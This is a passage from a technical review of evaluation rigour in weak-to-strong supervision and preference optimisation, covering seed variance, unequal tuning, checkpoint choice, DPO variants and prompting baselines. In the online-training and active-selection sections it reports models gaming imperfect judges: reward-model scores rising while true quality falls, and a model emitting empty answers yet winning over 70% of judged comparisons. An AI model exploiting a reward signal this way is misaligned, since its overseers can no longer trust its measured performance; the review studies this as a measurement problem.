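When Hochlehnert and colleagues then compared methods under one standard setup, several reinforcement-learning methods that started from the same small model lost most of their reported advantage. The reported gains for the OpenRS models were 10% to 15%, but the three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the starting model. STILL-3 and Light-R1 showed no significant improvement overall. II-Thought and FastCuRL did better on AIME 2024 but did not clearly keep their advantage on the 2025 problems. DeepScaleR's gain of about 8 points held in both years. Gains from supervised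 finetuning on a larger model's solutions also held up well, and one such model rose from 12.3% to 30.5%.

A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. STILL-3 scored 6 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024, or about 2.6 standard errors counting only the randomness in the model's choice of words. Its lead was 1.7 points on AIME 2025, so the larger gain may have been specific to the 2024 questions.

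Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one trained model per method, so their results cannot show how much a method would vary if retrained. The variation in word choice applies to weak-to-strong studies with written solutions, but not to those with two-way classification. Prompt and hardware effects distort comparisons most when a paper copies a competing method's score from an earlier publication, and less when researchers run both methods on the same machines with the same prompts.

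### A preregistered replication

Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, tested a new training signal for a program that learned GuanDan, a card game for two teams of two, by playing against itself. A match consists of many rounds, and the signal was based on how much each round changed a team's predicted chance of winning the match. In the first five seeds, the signal raised the win rate three times, with an average gain of 1.7 points. The researchers then preregistered their analysis before training five more seeds, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The signal did not help in any of the new seeds, and the win rate fell by an average of 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.2.

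Across all ten seeds, Zou and colleagues report an average loss of 1.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Combining the two five-seed averages gives a loss of only about half a point, but neither figure supports a benefit. The evidence that the signal does harm is weaker. The five new effects happened to lie very close together, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, compared with 7.6 for the first five. The new seeds had more evaluation matches, which explains part of that difference, but their interval is probably still too narrow.

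One model trained with the new signal beat its matched baseline, winning 57% of 2,000 matches. This is strong evidence that the model is better than its baseline, but hardly any evidence that the method is better, because the model came from one favourable seed. Self-play is very different from weak-to-strong supervision and usually much less stable, so we can't assume that results vary as much between seeds in weak-to-strong experiments. But a weak-to-strong paper that tests a single student on thousands of questions has the same problem, because adding questions doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed.

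### How a seed changes a finetuned model

According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a seed affects finetuning through the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights. In early BERT experiments, reported in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), the two contributed about equally to the variation in results. On small datasets, some runs scored little better than always giving the most common answer.

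The order of the examples matters because each update changes the model that the next batch acts on, so two runs that see the same examples in different orders usually end with different weights. Starting values matter even with LoRA, where every run begins with the same behaviour. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices to a layer. The first matrix normally starts at zero, so the adapter initially leaves the pretrained model unchanged. The second starts with random values, which determine the directions the first updates can take. In the Greek experiments of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the seed controlled only the second matrix's starting values and the order of the data, and this produced a spread of 7.7 points.

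Runs can also diverge in a third way, when the student's own predictions are used in its training. A small early difference between two runs then changes what each run learns from next. Majority-vote training, the confidence loss, and weak-to-strong methods that let a student relabel its data all have this feedback, but naive finetuning on fixed weak labels does not. This is a reason to measure the variation of methods with feedback separately, instead of assuming that they vary as little as the naive baseline.

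Repeating finetuning with new seeds does not measure the randomness of pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) measured both sources of variation by finetuning 43 separately pretrained models ten times each. Generalisation scores had a standard deviation of 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 between finetuning runs of the same model. Weak-to-strong studies generally download the result of a single pretraining run for each model, so their repeated finetuning runs cannot show whether a gain depends on that pretraining run.

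Some of the variation between seeds comes from the test rather than from differences in model quality. Two equally good models make different mistakes, so one will score higher on a finite test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained many image classifiers whose accuracy averaged 94.4%, though some seeds exceeded 95%. It then scored the same classifiers on two separate sets of images. Classifiers that did well on one set hardly did better on the other, with a correlation of only 0.03, as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports. The 2026 paper found correlations of 0.96 and 0.46 for resistance to small changes in the input, so some seeds do produce more resistant models.

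A standard deviation between seeds on a fixed test already includes some luck with the questions. Researchers who add a separate allowance for the choice of questions when calculating how many runs they need therefore count part of the noise twice.

### Seed variation in weak-to-strong runs

Jeon and colleagues provide the most useful measurements from weak-to-strong runs. Their scores barely varied between runs on Amazon reviews but varied widely on wildlife photographs. On each dataset, RAVEN and its best competitor varied by similar amounts. The strong student learned only a final linear layer on a frozen pretrained model, so its own seed could have little effect, and the wide spread on photographs probably came mostly from the supervisors. Jeon and colleagues also trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their seeds, and these varied much more on unfamiliar data than on data like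 their training data. Unfamiliar data can't fully explain the spread on photographs, though, because the Amazon experiment also tested supervisors on new reviewers and its scores barely varied.

Other weak-to-strong papers add little, but ordinary finetuning studies show how wide the range can be:

- Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found standard deviations from 0.2 points on a mathematics test to 1.6 on instruction following.
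- *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models to teach, reports 2.0 points overall, with more variation on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones.
- *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to design teams of AI agents, had standard deviations mostly below 0.6 on single benchmarks and at most 0.2 on the average of all its benchmarks.
- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives a variance of 18.2 for RTE, a small language-understanding dataset. If that is in squared points, the standard deviation is 4.3.

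The *PRISM* result supports averaging over datasets, which reduces seed noise as well as noise from the questions.

The table converts these figures into the chance that a method with no true advantage beats its competitor by at least 1, 2 or 3 points when each gets a single run. The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed and, where only one standard deviation is given, that both methods vary equally. Most of the standard deviations come from three runs, so the true values could be half as large or several times larger. In nine of the twelve rows, a method with no true advantage would lead by at least 1 point in more than 15% of comparisons. A 3-point lead is convincing in some settings but almost no evidence in others, so weak-to-strong researchers need to measure the variation in their own experiments, preferably by training new supervisors as well as new students.

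| Setting | Runs | Standard deviation (points) | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | How far it carries over to weak-to-strong work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, Amazon reviews | 3 | 0.1 | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | Directly, but from one dataset |
| Jeon and colleagues, wildlife photographs | 10 | 3.5 and 3.9 | 42% | 35% | 28% | Directly, for images unlike the supervisor's training data |
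| Xu and colleagues, majority vote | 3 | 3.5 | 42% | 34% | 27% | Fairly well: imperfect labels, but the student's own |
| Xu and colleagues, STaR | 3 | 0.8 | 17% | 3% | 0.2% | Partly: the ground truth filters the training data |
| Wu and colleagues, offensive language | 3 | 0.2 and 1.8 | 29% | 14% | 5% | Partly: similar tasks, but a stronger teacher |
| *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, RTE | 5 | 4.3 | 43% | 37% | 31% | Partly: a similar kind of task, but correct labels |
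| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | 4.4 | 44% | 37% | 31% | Partly: LoRA finetuning, but on reasoning in Greek |
| Ren and colleagues, instruction following | 3 | 1.6 | 33% | 19% | 9% | Loosely: long written solutions, and the most variable benchmark |
| *Sherpa* | 3 | 2.0 | 36% | 24% | 14% | Loosely: the score is that of the pupils it teaches |
| *SD-Search* | 5 | 0.8 | 19% | 4% | 0.4% | Loosely: reinforcement learning with a search engine |
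| *PRISM*, typical benchmark | 3 | 0.6 | 12% | 0.9% | <0.1% | Loosely: a very different task |
| *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* | 3 | 0.2 | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | Loosely: a stronger teacher, and an average over five benchmarks |

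## Experiments that equalise tuning and checkpoint choice

A comparison is unfair if researchers tuned one method more than the other, even if they rerun both with new seeds. A new weak-to-strong method usually has extra settings, such as the weight *α* in the confidence loss, and researchers try several values before they publish. They may run the baseline only once, with its default settings. The extra tuning raises the new method's score partly by luck and partly through real improvements that the baseline might also have gained from tuning.

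### How extra tries create a lead

Picking the best of several equally good settings inflates a score just as picking the best seed does. If the scores differ only by normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*, the average inflation is 1.2*s* for five settings, 1.5*s* for ten, 1.9*s* for 20 and 2.5*s* for 100. The inflation grows slowly but without limit as more settings are tried, which is a problem for automated searches with unlimited test submissions.

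Suppose that a new method and its baseline both have a true accuracy of 70% at every setting, and that *s* is 1 point. The new method gets 20 tries and the baseline gets one. On average, the researcher will report 71.9% for the new method and 70.0% for the baseline. The new method will lead by more than 1 point in 78% of comparisons. If a significance test treats the two scores as single runs, the new method will appear significantly better 21% of the time, when this should happen 2.5% of the time. If the baseline also gets 20 tries, both scores will be inflated by the same amount on average, provided that they are equally noisy.

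In practice, some settings really are better than others. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of *τ*, the measured scores have a variance of *τ*² + *s*², and on average a fraction *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²) of the winner's lead is real. The table splits the lead of the best of 20 settings over an average setting tried once into its real and spurious parts, with *s* = 1 point.

| *τ* (points) | Apparent lead | Real benefit of tuning | Luck |
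|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 0.5 |

Retraining the winning setting with a new seed and testing it on new questions removes the part of its score that came from luck. The real benefit of tuning remains, and it will look like an advantage of the new method until someone tunes the baseline too. In the bottom row of the table, more than 7 points of the lead would remain however many new seeds were used. Default settings are usually better than average, so the table probably overstates the baseline's disadvantage.

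### What ground truth adds to checkpoint choice

Choosing a checkpoint is also a form of tuning. In the reward-modelling experiments of Burns and colleagues, accuracy often started to fall well before the end of the first epoch when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. When the two were closer in strength, accuracy typically kept rising to the end.

On the language tasks, choosing the checkpoint by ground truth raised PGR by 0.15 over the final checkpoint, and choosing it by weak labels achieved only about a third of that gain. On reward modelling, choosing by ground truth raised PGR by about 0.05 over the final checkpoint, which is large for a task where PGR was usually about 0.1. Burns and colleagues note that noisy evaluations may slightly inflate the scores of checkpoints chosen by ground truth. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the inflation should be smaller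 than if the best were chosen from the same number of separate runs.

The confidence loss makes checkpoint choice less important because it reduces overfitting to the weak labels. For large gaps between supervisor and student, choosing checkpoints by ground truth instead of weak labels raised PGR by about 0.15 under naive finetuning but only about 0.05 under the confidence loss. The confidence loss's lead over naive finetuning would therefore be about 0.10 smaller if both methods used ground truth to choose checkpoints. That is small compared with a rise in PGR from 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But none of the PGR gains that Lang and colleagues reported over the best competitor exceeded 0.10, so changing the stopping rule could matter as much as changing the method.

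Burns and colleagues checked students against ground truth during development, so they might have kept changes that only looked good by luck. But the rise to nearly 0.8 came from GPT-4, which they had held out, so it cannot result from picking whatever happened to work on that model. However, about half of the tasks included in the median were used during development.

### Tuning without the answers

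People supervising a superhuman model could not use ground truth to choose a learning rate or a checkpoint, so a researcher who does so may report results that those people could not achieve. But if the researcher does no tuning, a comparison of methods may only show which one the default settings suit best.

One substitute is weak labels on separate validation questions, which EleutherAI used to choose checkpoints. But a student that corrects its supervisor's mistakes will score worse on weak labels than one that copies those mistakes, so this rule puts methods that encourage disagreement with the supervisor at a disadvantage.

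Researchers can also tune on some tasks with known answers and apply the same settings to other tasks. This is a reasonable model of supervisors who can check easy work but not hard work, and it resembles what Burns and colleagues did. It works only if good settings carry over between tasks and model sizes. Experts might be able to verify a few answers on the hard task itself, but then researchers should train the baseline on those answers too.

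Giving both methods the same access to ground truth still tests the narrower claim that the new method's best result is better than the baseline's. If a gain disappears in that comparison, the new method probably has no higher potential than the baseline, though it may still be easier to tune. Researchers who save their checkpoints can report results under both weak-label and ground-truth selection without more training.

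### How much tuning matters in preference optimisation

Weak-to-strong research has few comparisons with equal tuning, but there are many in preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers where one is better than the other. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the loss

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

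Here *π*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) and *π*(*y*<sub>l</sub>) are the model's probabilities for the better and the worse answer, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The function *σ* converts the expression in brackets to a number between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and *β* controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

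Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of DPO, much as they have proposed variants of naive finetuning. The labels in DPO research are usually better than a weak supervisor's, and researchers can tune with the same kind of judge they use for testing. So these studies provide evidence about unequal tuning and modified losses in general, but they don't test learning from weak labels.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and *β*. For the model with 4 billion weights, the best combination scored about 295 points above the worst on Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. A gap of that size means winning about 84% of comparisons. DPO's total improvement over the starting model was only 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse. A new method that is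 no better than well-tuned DPO could therefore appear to be a large improvement if it is compared with poorly tuned DPO.

Mahadik and colleagues also found that two shortcuts for tuning were unreliable. The first was to choose the setting with the lowest loss on validation pairs. On a scale where 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst, this choice averaged between 0.50 and 0.62, depending on the benchmarks. The loss depends on *β*, which makes values at different *β* hard to compare. But even with *β* fixed, the correlation between low loss and good overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. The second shortcut was to reuse settings from a different model size or dataset, and these often did not carry over. Weak-to-strong researchers who tune on small models or on tasks with known answers may have the same problem.

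The first 20% to 30% of training often helped predict which settings would do well. Researchers could therefore stop the worst runs early and use the saved compute to tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. This would need some care in weak-to-strong training, because a student that leads early may later learn its supervisor's mistakes.

### The 2024 comparisons

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a common practice of comparing a new method's best result from a settings search with a baseline at fixed defaults. They instead tuned the settings of three methods, using Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model. The methods were DPO, a version of DPO that divides by answer length, and SimPO, which also adjusts for length but drops the frozen copy and requires a minimum margin between the two answers.

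Ahrabian and colleagues found that the three methods, each at its best settings, had average reward-model scores within 0.05 of each other, with DPO at 1.6. DPO's answers beat SimPO's in 47.5% of direct comparisons. When the comparison instead used the model at the 75th percentile of each method's settings, DPO won 44.3%. SimPO's advantage was therefore mostly that it was easier to tune. This matters more in weak-to-strong supervision than in ordinary training, because supervisors without ground truth would struggle to find the best setting.

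Even this search gave SimPO more tries than DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own two settings, against five values of *β* for DPO. *Pre-DPO* (2025), a method paper that tuned its baselines separately for fairness, had a smaller imbalance, with 12 combinations for SimPO and seven for DPO before the search over learning rates. Methods with more settings get more chances to score well by luck unless researchers fix the total number of runs.

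Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, similarly found no variant that beat DPO on school mathematics. They trained a model with 11 billion weights to prefer correct solution steps over copies with altered digits, and tuned each method separately. DPO scored 58.9% on GSM8K, ahead of IPO (56.4%), ORPO (55.4%) and KTO (54.6%).

But the tuning favoured DPO. Lahlou and colleagues searched over its learning rate, number of passes and *β*, then reused the first two for IPO and KTO and varied only *β*. For ORPO, the best learning rate and the best weight in the loss were both the lowest values tried. That learning rate was 800 times lower than DPO's, and ORPO scored within 0.01 points of the model trained only on correct solutions. The search may have missed the settings at which ORPO works. Lahlou and colleagues also chose settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test questions, so the reported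 scores include some luck. The experiment shows that DPO is hard to beat when well tuned, but not that the variants are worse.

### The 2025 and 2026 comparisons

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods more evenly, trying at least six values of *β* and four learning rates for each. ORPO and a method called ASFT originally had no *β*, so they added one. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, tuning *β* raised ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On a summarisation task with a smaller model, ASFT gained 43 points, so testing only the untuned version would have badly underestimated it.

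Most of the advantages that earlier papers claimed over DPO disappeared after tuning. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, DPO won 19.0% of comparisons and SimPO, the best method, won 21.5%. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

One larger difference remained, between pairwise and pointwise methods. Four of the eight methods, including DPO and SimPO, are pairwise, so their losses depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise and push each answer's score up or down separately. On ArenaHard, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% and the pointwise methods between 13.5% and 17.3%. There are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight, and only one of them picks the four highest scorers, which gives the reported p-value of 0.014.

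That p-value would mean less if the grouping came from the same results. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same complete separation with Mistral 7B, a model from another family. They also averaged each method's three best settings on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-weight Llama model, and every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one, so a single lucky setting can't explain the gap. The results were mixed with a smaller Llama model.

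In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested more variants but did not tune them. Li trained DPO and 19 variants on GSM8K with five seeds each and the same model, data and code. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about 1 point and that people can safely use ordinary DPO.

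The experiment was too small to support such a strong conclusion. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO (p = 0.013) and another variant 3.9 points more (p = 0.019), but neither difference met the corrected threshold of 0.0026. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If a variant's scores vary as much, five seeds give 80% power to detect a true gain of about 4.6 points before the correction and between 7 and 8 points after it, not the 1 point that Li states. Several variants could therefore be a few points better than DPO.

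The only significant difference was that SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. Li intended to use each method's published default settings, but ran SimPO with *β* = 0.1, a tenth of the lowest value that Ahrabian and colleagues tried, which may explain the poor result. With the same learning rate and *β*, SimPO scored 2 points above DPO on a model with 7 billion weights. Li may be right to attribute the reversal to model size, but a fixed setting can also suit one size better than another, as Mahadik and colleagues found for DPO.

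Li also found that a software bug had kept the seed from changing the order of the training data. In the main comparison of methods, three DPO runs with different seeds had all scored 51.18%. After the fix, three new runs averaged 49.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6. Identical scores across seeds are more likely to come from such a bug than from a very stable method.

### A gain that depended on ground truth

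Online training has shown a much larger advantage than most changes to the loss. In online training, the model keeps producing new answers and learns from their scores, while DPO normally learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. In Li's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an online method scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%, with standard deviations of about 0.6 points over three seeds each. The 8.9-point lead is far too large to be seed noise, although neither method was individually tuned. On MATH, a harder test that the models had not trained on, the lead was only 0.1 points.

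Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, studied online training with better controls. A large reward model's preferences defined the ground truth. They chose settings and checkpoints on 1,024 prompts, tested on a separate 1,024, and trained the best setting of each method three times with an 8-billion-weight model. DPO won 70.5% of test comparisons with the starting model, SimPO won 71.6%, and their own offline method, RPO-bwd, won 69.1%. These are about equal given the 95% intervals of 1 to 1.5 points either way. KTO won only 65.8%.

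Sun and colleagues' online version of RPO-bwd, with four answers per prompt, had a win rate of 78.6%, compared with 70.2% for the offline version. This gain persisted with tuning, separate test prompts and repeated training. The online version also led in a single run with a 70-billion-parameter model, by 85.7% to 77.1%.

But the online method could use the true judge to score every new answer during training. Sun and colleagues then replaced this judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, which is closer to what developers have when the labels come from people. With the smaller model, the online win rate fell to 57.3%, well below that of offline DPO. The reward model's scores kept rising during training while the true judge's scores fell, much as a weak-to-strong student can fit its supervisor's labels better while becoming less accurate. With the larger model, online training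 with the reward model won 52.9% of comparisons, barely better than no preference training.

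## Experiments that use stronger baselines

A new method can beat naive finetuning on every seed with an equal tuning budget and still not be worth using, because a simpler method may beat both. The obvious simpler methods to test are prompting the strong model, training it on only the most confident weak labels, and training it on a few correct labels. These baselines use different information, so not all of them are fair comparisons for a method that uses only weak labels.

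| Baseline | Information it uses | Fair where nobody has ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples (zero-shot) | A description of the task | Yes, unless someone chose the wording by checking it against correct answers |
| Prompt with a few weakly labelled examples (few-shot) | The description and a handful of weak labels | Yes, on the same condition |
| Most confident weak labels | The weak labels and the supervisor's probabilities | Yes, unless someone tuned the cutoff on ground truth |
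| A few correct labels | Ground truth for some examples | Only against methods that also use correct labels, for instance to choose settings |

### Prompting the strong model

Burns and colleagues tried prompting on seven of their language tasks. Most model sizes did badly with either no examples or five correctly labelled ones, but accuracy rose steeply for the largest models. With five correct examples, the largest models were competitive on many tasks with models finetuned on the ground truth. Replacing the correct labels in the prompt with weak ones lowered accuracy, but the largest students still did about as well as with naive finetuning on the whole weakly labelled dataset, and sometimes better. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally beat both methods.

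When the student is very large, a method that gains a few points over naive finetuning may do no better than a five-line prompt. Papers do not always test this. For example, Lang and colleagues use six baselines, all of which finetune the student rather than prompt it.

Some readers objected to the whole setup because of the prompting results, arguing that if a handful of examples recovers much of the gap, the strong model already knew the task and the supervisor taught it very little. Burns and colleagues would agree, since they want the supervisor to bring out existing knowledge. The objection applies more strongly to comparisons between methods, because when knowledge is this easy to bring out, a difference of a few points between two methods may not predict which would work better on knowledge that is hard to bring out.

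Burns and colleagues caution, however, that prompting may be an unrealistically strong baseline on these datasets. They conjecture that seeing these tasks in pretraining, at least indirectly, helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompting works best on text to which the model already assigns high probability. If so, prompting would do worse on superhuman knowledge that no one has written down. They did not test this conjecture. Their image experiment avoids the problem because the student had seen no class labels in pretraining and could not be prompted, and the student still did clearly better than its supervisor.

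Chess experiments can hide a drop in performance if they don't report how well the model did before finetuning. The pretraining data included games by reasonably strong players, written as lists of moves, so a model can attempt a puzzle before finetuning by continuing the list. Burns and colleagues found that finetuning on 50,000 puzzles labelled by a much weaker supervisor sometimes made the model worse.

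PGR does not reveal this kind of damage because it measures from the supervisor's score. Suppose the supervisor solves 10% of puzzles, the strong model solves 40% before training and 30% after, and the ceiling is 80%. PGR is still 0.29, even though training lowered the model's accuracy by 10 points. A new method that brought the trained model to 35% would raise PGR to 0.36 but leave the model 5 points below where it started. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* avoids this problem by measuring each student's gain from its own starting accuracy.

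### When the prompt itself is poor

A prompting baseline can be too weak as well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses no weak supervisor. ICM starts from about eight examples with random labels and adds labels one at a time. It favours label sets in which the strong model can predict each label from the others, and it penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The strong model then trains on the finished labels.

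ICM's results were close to those from training on correct labels. On judging solutions to GSM8K problems, ICM scored 77.0% and training on correct labels scored 78.1%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the scores were 90.9% and 92.0%. Zero-shot prompting was often no better than guessing, so ICM's gain over it looked very large.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, then tested simpler alternatives. The original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number rather than a word. Removing the space helped zero-shot prompting a little and few-shot prompting more. Prompting with a few randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. Random labels can help because even wrongly labelled examples show the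 model the format and the kind of question. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired replies to users, prompting with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of few-shot prompting with correct labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues got even better results by feeding the model's predictions back to it as new examples and correcting any contradictions between them. This simple combination recovered 83% to 100% of the gap, so most of ICM's apparent advantage over prompting didn't need its more elaborate method. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

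However, prompting and similar simple techniques are hardest to beat when the training set is small. These experiments used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, finetuning on correct labels improved by roughly 10 points, while the unsupervised techniques mostly stayed about the same or dropped to near chance.

### Datasets on which prompting fails

Standard datasets also make prompting look better than it is, because correctness is usually the most obvious thing to ask about. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where something else is more obvious. They tested prompting methods and probes, some with no labels and some with correct labels only for a much easier task.

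The first experiments tested misleading features. The model had to say which of two GSM8K solutions was right, and the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and changing its tense did so by at most 2. On a dataset of political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

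The next challenge was imbalanced training data. Methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. The only method to exceed an AUC of 0.75 was a probe that the imbalance could not affect, because it was trained on labelled comparisons of numbers. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance only partly explains the low scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, notes that unsupervised methods already did poorly on balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length.

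To test methods on unanswerable questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics, which is 50% if the method treats both kinds of question alike. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well. One prompting method rated all the politically liberal answers as correct.

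The study did not include finetuning or weak-to-strong methods, so it cannot show whether they would do better. They might, because weak labels carry information that a prompt may lack. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the "better" of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since the model had no information about this preference. Labels from a supervisor trained on the preference would convey it, along with the supervisor's mistakes. But if the supervisor also believed the professor, its labels would reflect that too. Comparing weak-to-strong methods with prompting on such datasets would be more informative than another comparison on SciQ.

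### Choosing which weak labels to use

A weak supervisor gives probabilities, so a researcher can keep only the labels furthest from 0.5. This filtering uses the same information as naive finetuning. However, the supervisor can be confidently wrong, and the remaining questions tend to be easy.

A method that selects labels should be compared with training on all the labels and with training on a random subset of the same size. Students can get worse as they learn more of their supervisor's mistakes, so training on any half of the labels might help. Only the comparison with a random subset can separate this effect from the benefit of selecting better labels.

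There is little evidence that confidence is a useful criterion for choosing predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues filled their prompts with only the model's most confident predictions, 64 "true" and 64 "false" out of 512. After one round, this helped on TruthfulQA but made little difference on GSM8K and Alpaca. After further rounds, it was hardly better than choosing predictions at random. They used the strong model's own confidence, so a weak supervisor's confidence could be more or less useful.

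*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of active and random selection in online DPO, with a judge's preferences as the labels. The active method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers whose implied rewards differed most. The baseline picked pairs at random. Each method used the same number of judged pairs and ran with three seeds.

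Across 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17. None of active selection's ten leads reached 1.5 standard errors, even though four were 18 to 23 points, because scores in those settings varied widely between seeds. Some of random selection's leads were much clearer. With Qwen3-1.7B as the model and GPT-5 mini as the judge, random selection won 85.1% of harmlessness comparisons with the starting model and active selection won 66.4%, with standard deviations of about 1 point. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per training cycle.

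Oh and colleagues propose one possible benefit of active selection, which is that it makes fragile training more stable. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with two of the judges, random choice lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by 10 and 12 points on average, while active choice left it almost unchanged. The standard deviations of 14 to 16 points suggest that some random-choice runs collapsed and others didn't. Their results on another dataset don't fit this explanation well. With Llama-3.2-3B and a weak judge, the active runs lost 9 points on average and the random ones gained 1. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often training collapses under either method.

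The win rates also need caution because the judge that scored the models was a stand-in for human preferences. In one run, the model ended up returning only empty answers, and its win rate was still above 70%. The experiment had no weak supervisor in the usual sense, but it gives a good reason to ask for a random-choice baseline whenever a weak-to-strong method selects data.

### Training on a few correct labels

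The clearest precedent for a stronger baseline overturning a field's results comes from weakly supervised learning, an older field that uses labels that take little effort to produce, such as those from keyword rules. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Weaker Than You Think* that the field's methods trained only on weak labels but used correct labels for validation, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Someone who has those correct labels could also train on them.

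Zhu and colleagues used eight English datasets for classifying text, identifying relations between words and recognizing names. They compared plain finetuning on weak labels with four more elaborate methods. Two use correct labels to reweight or fix the weak ones, and the other two train the model on its own predictions. They ran every method five times, starting from the same pretrained model, RoBERTa-base.

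Finetuning directly on the validation sets, which had between 178 and 12,000 examples, beat all the weakly supervised methods in almost every case. The researchers then reduced the number of correctly labelled examples. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the best elaborate weakly supervised methods, still did better than direct finetuning. With ten per class, direct finetuning was ahead on three of the four text classification datasets, and it needed 10 to 20 per class to get ahead on the relation datasets. For recognising names, it needed 50 labelled sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other, where 400 is only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences. Direct finetuning probably could have done better, because it used fixed settings and no validation data.

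The next experiment used weak validation labels instead of correct ones to choose the methods' settings. The methods then barely improved on the weak labels themselves and did no better than with settings picked at random, so their reported success had depended on the correct labels.

Finally, Zhu and colleagues let every method use both the weak and the correct labels. A simple method, finetuning on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, matched or beat the elaborate methods on every dataset, even with only five correct labels per class. With 50 correct labels per class (or 500 correctly labeled sentences), finetuning on the weak labels first improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

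The correct labels helped most when about half of them contradicted the weak labels, and performance fell substantially once more than 70% agreed. This mix is hard to get in weak-to-strong supervision. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time, about 80% of a random sample of correct labels will agree with it, and nobody can pick out the disagreements without already knowing the answers.

### Does the precedent carry over?

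Weak-to-strong students usually beat their supervisors even without any correct validation labels. EleutherAI used weak labels to choose its checkpoints and still found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets. Better pretraining may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues found that a model pretrained on a million words struggled to beat its weak labels at any point, while one pretrained on 100 billion words learned the correct pattern before it learned the errors. Some errors are also harder to copy than others. A model can learn a keyword rule exactly, but Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did.

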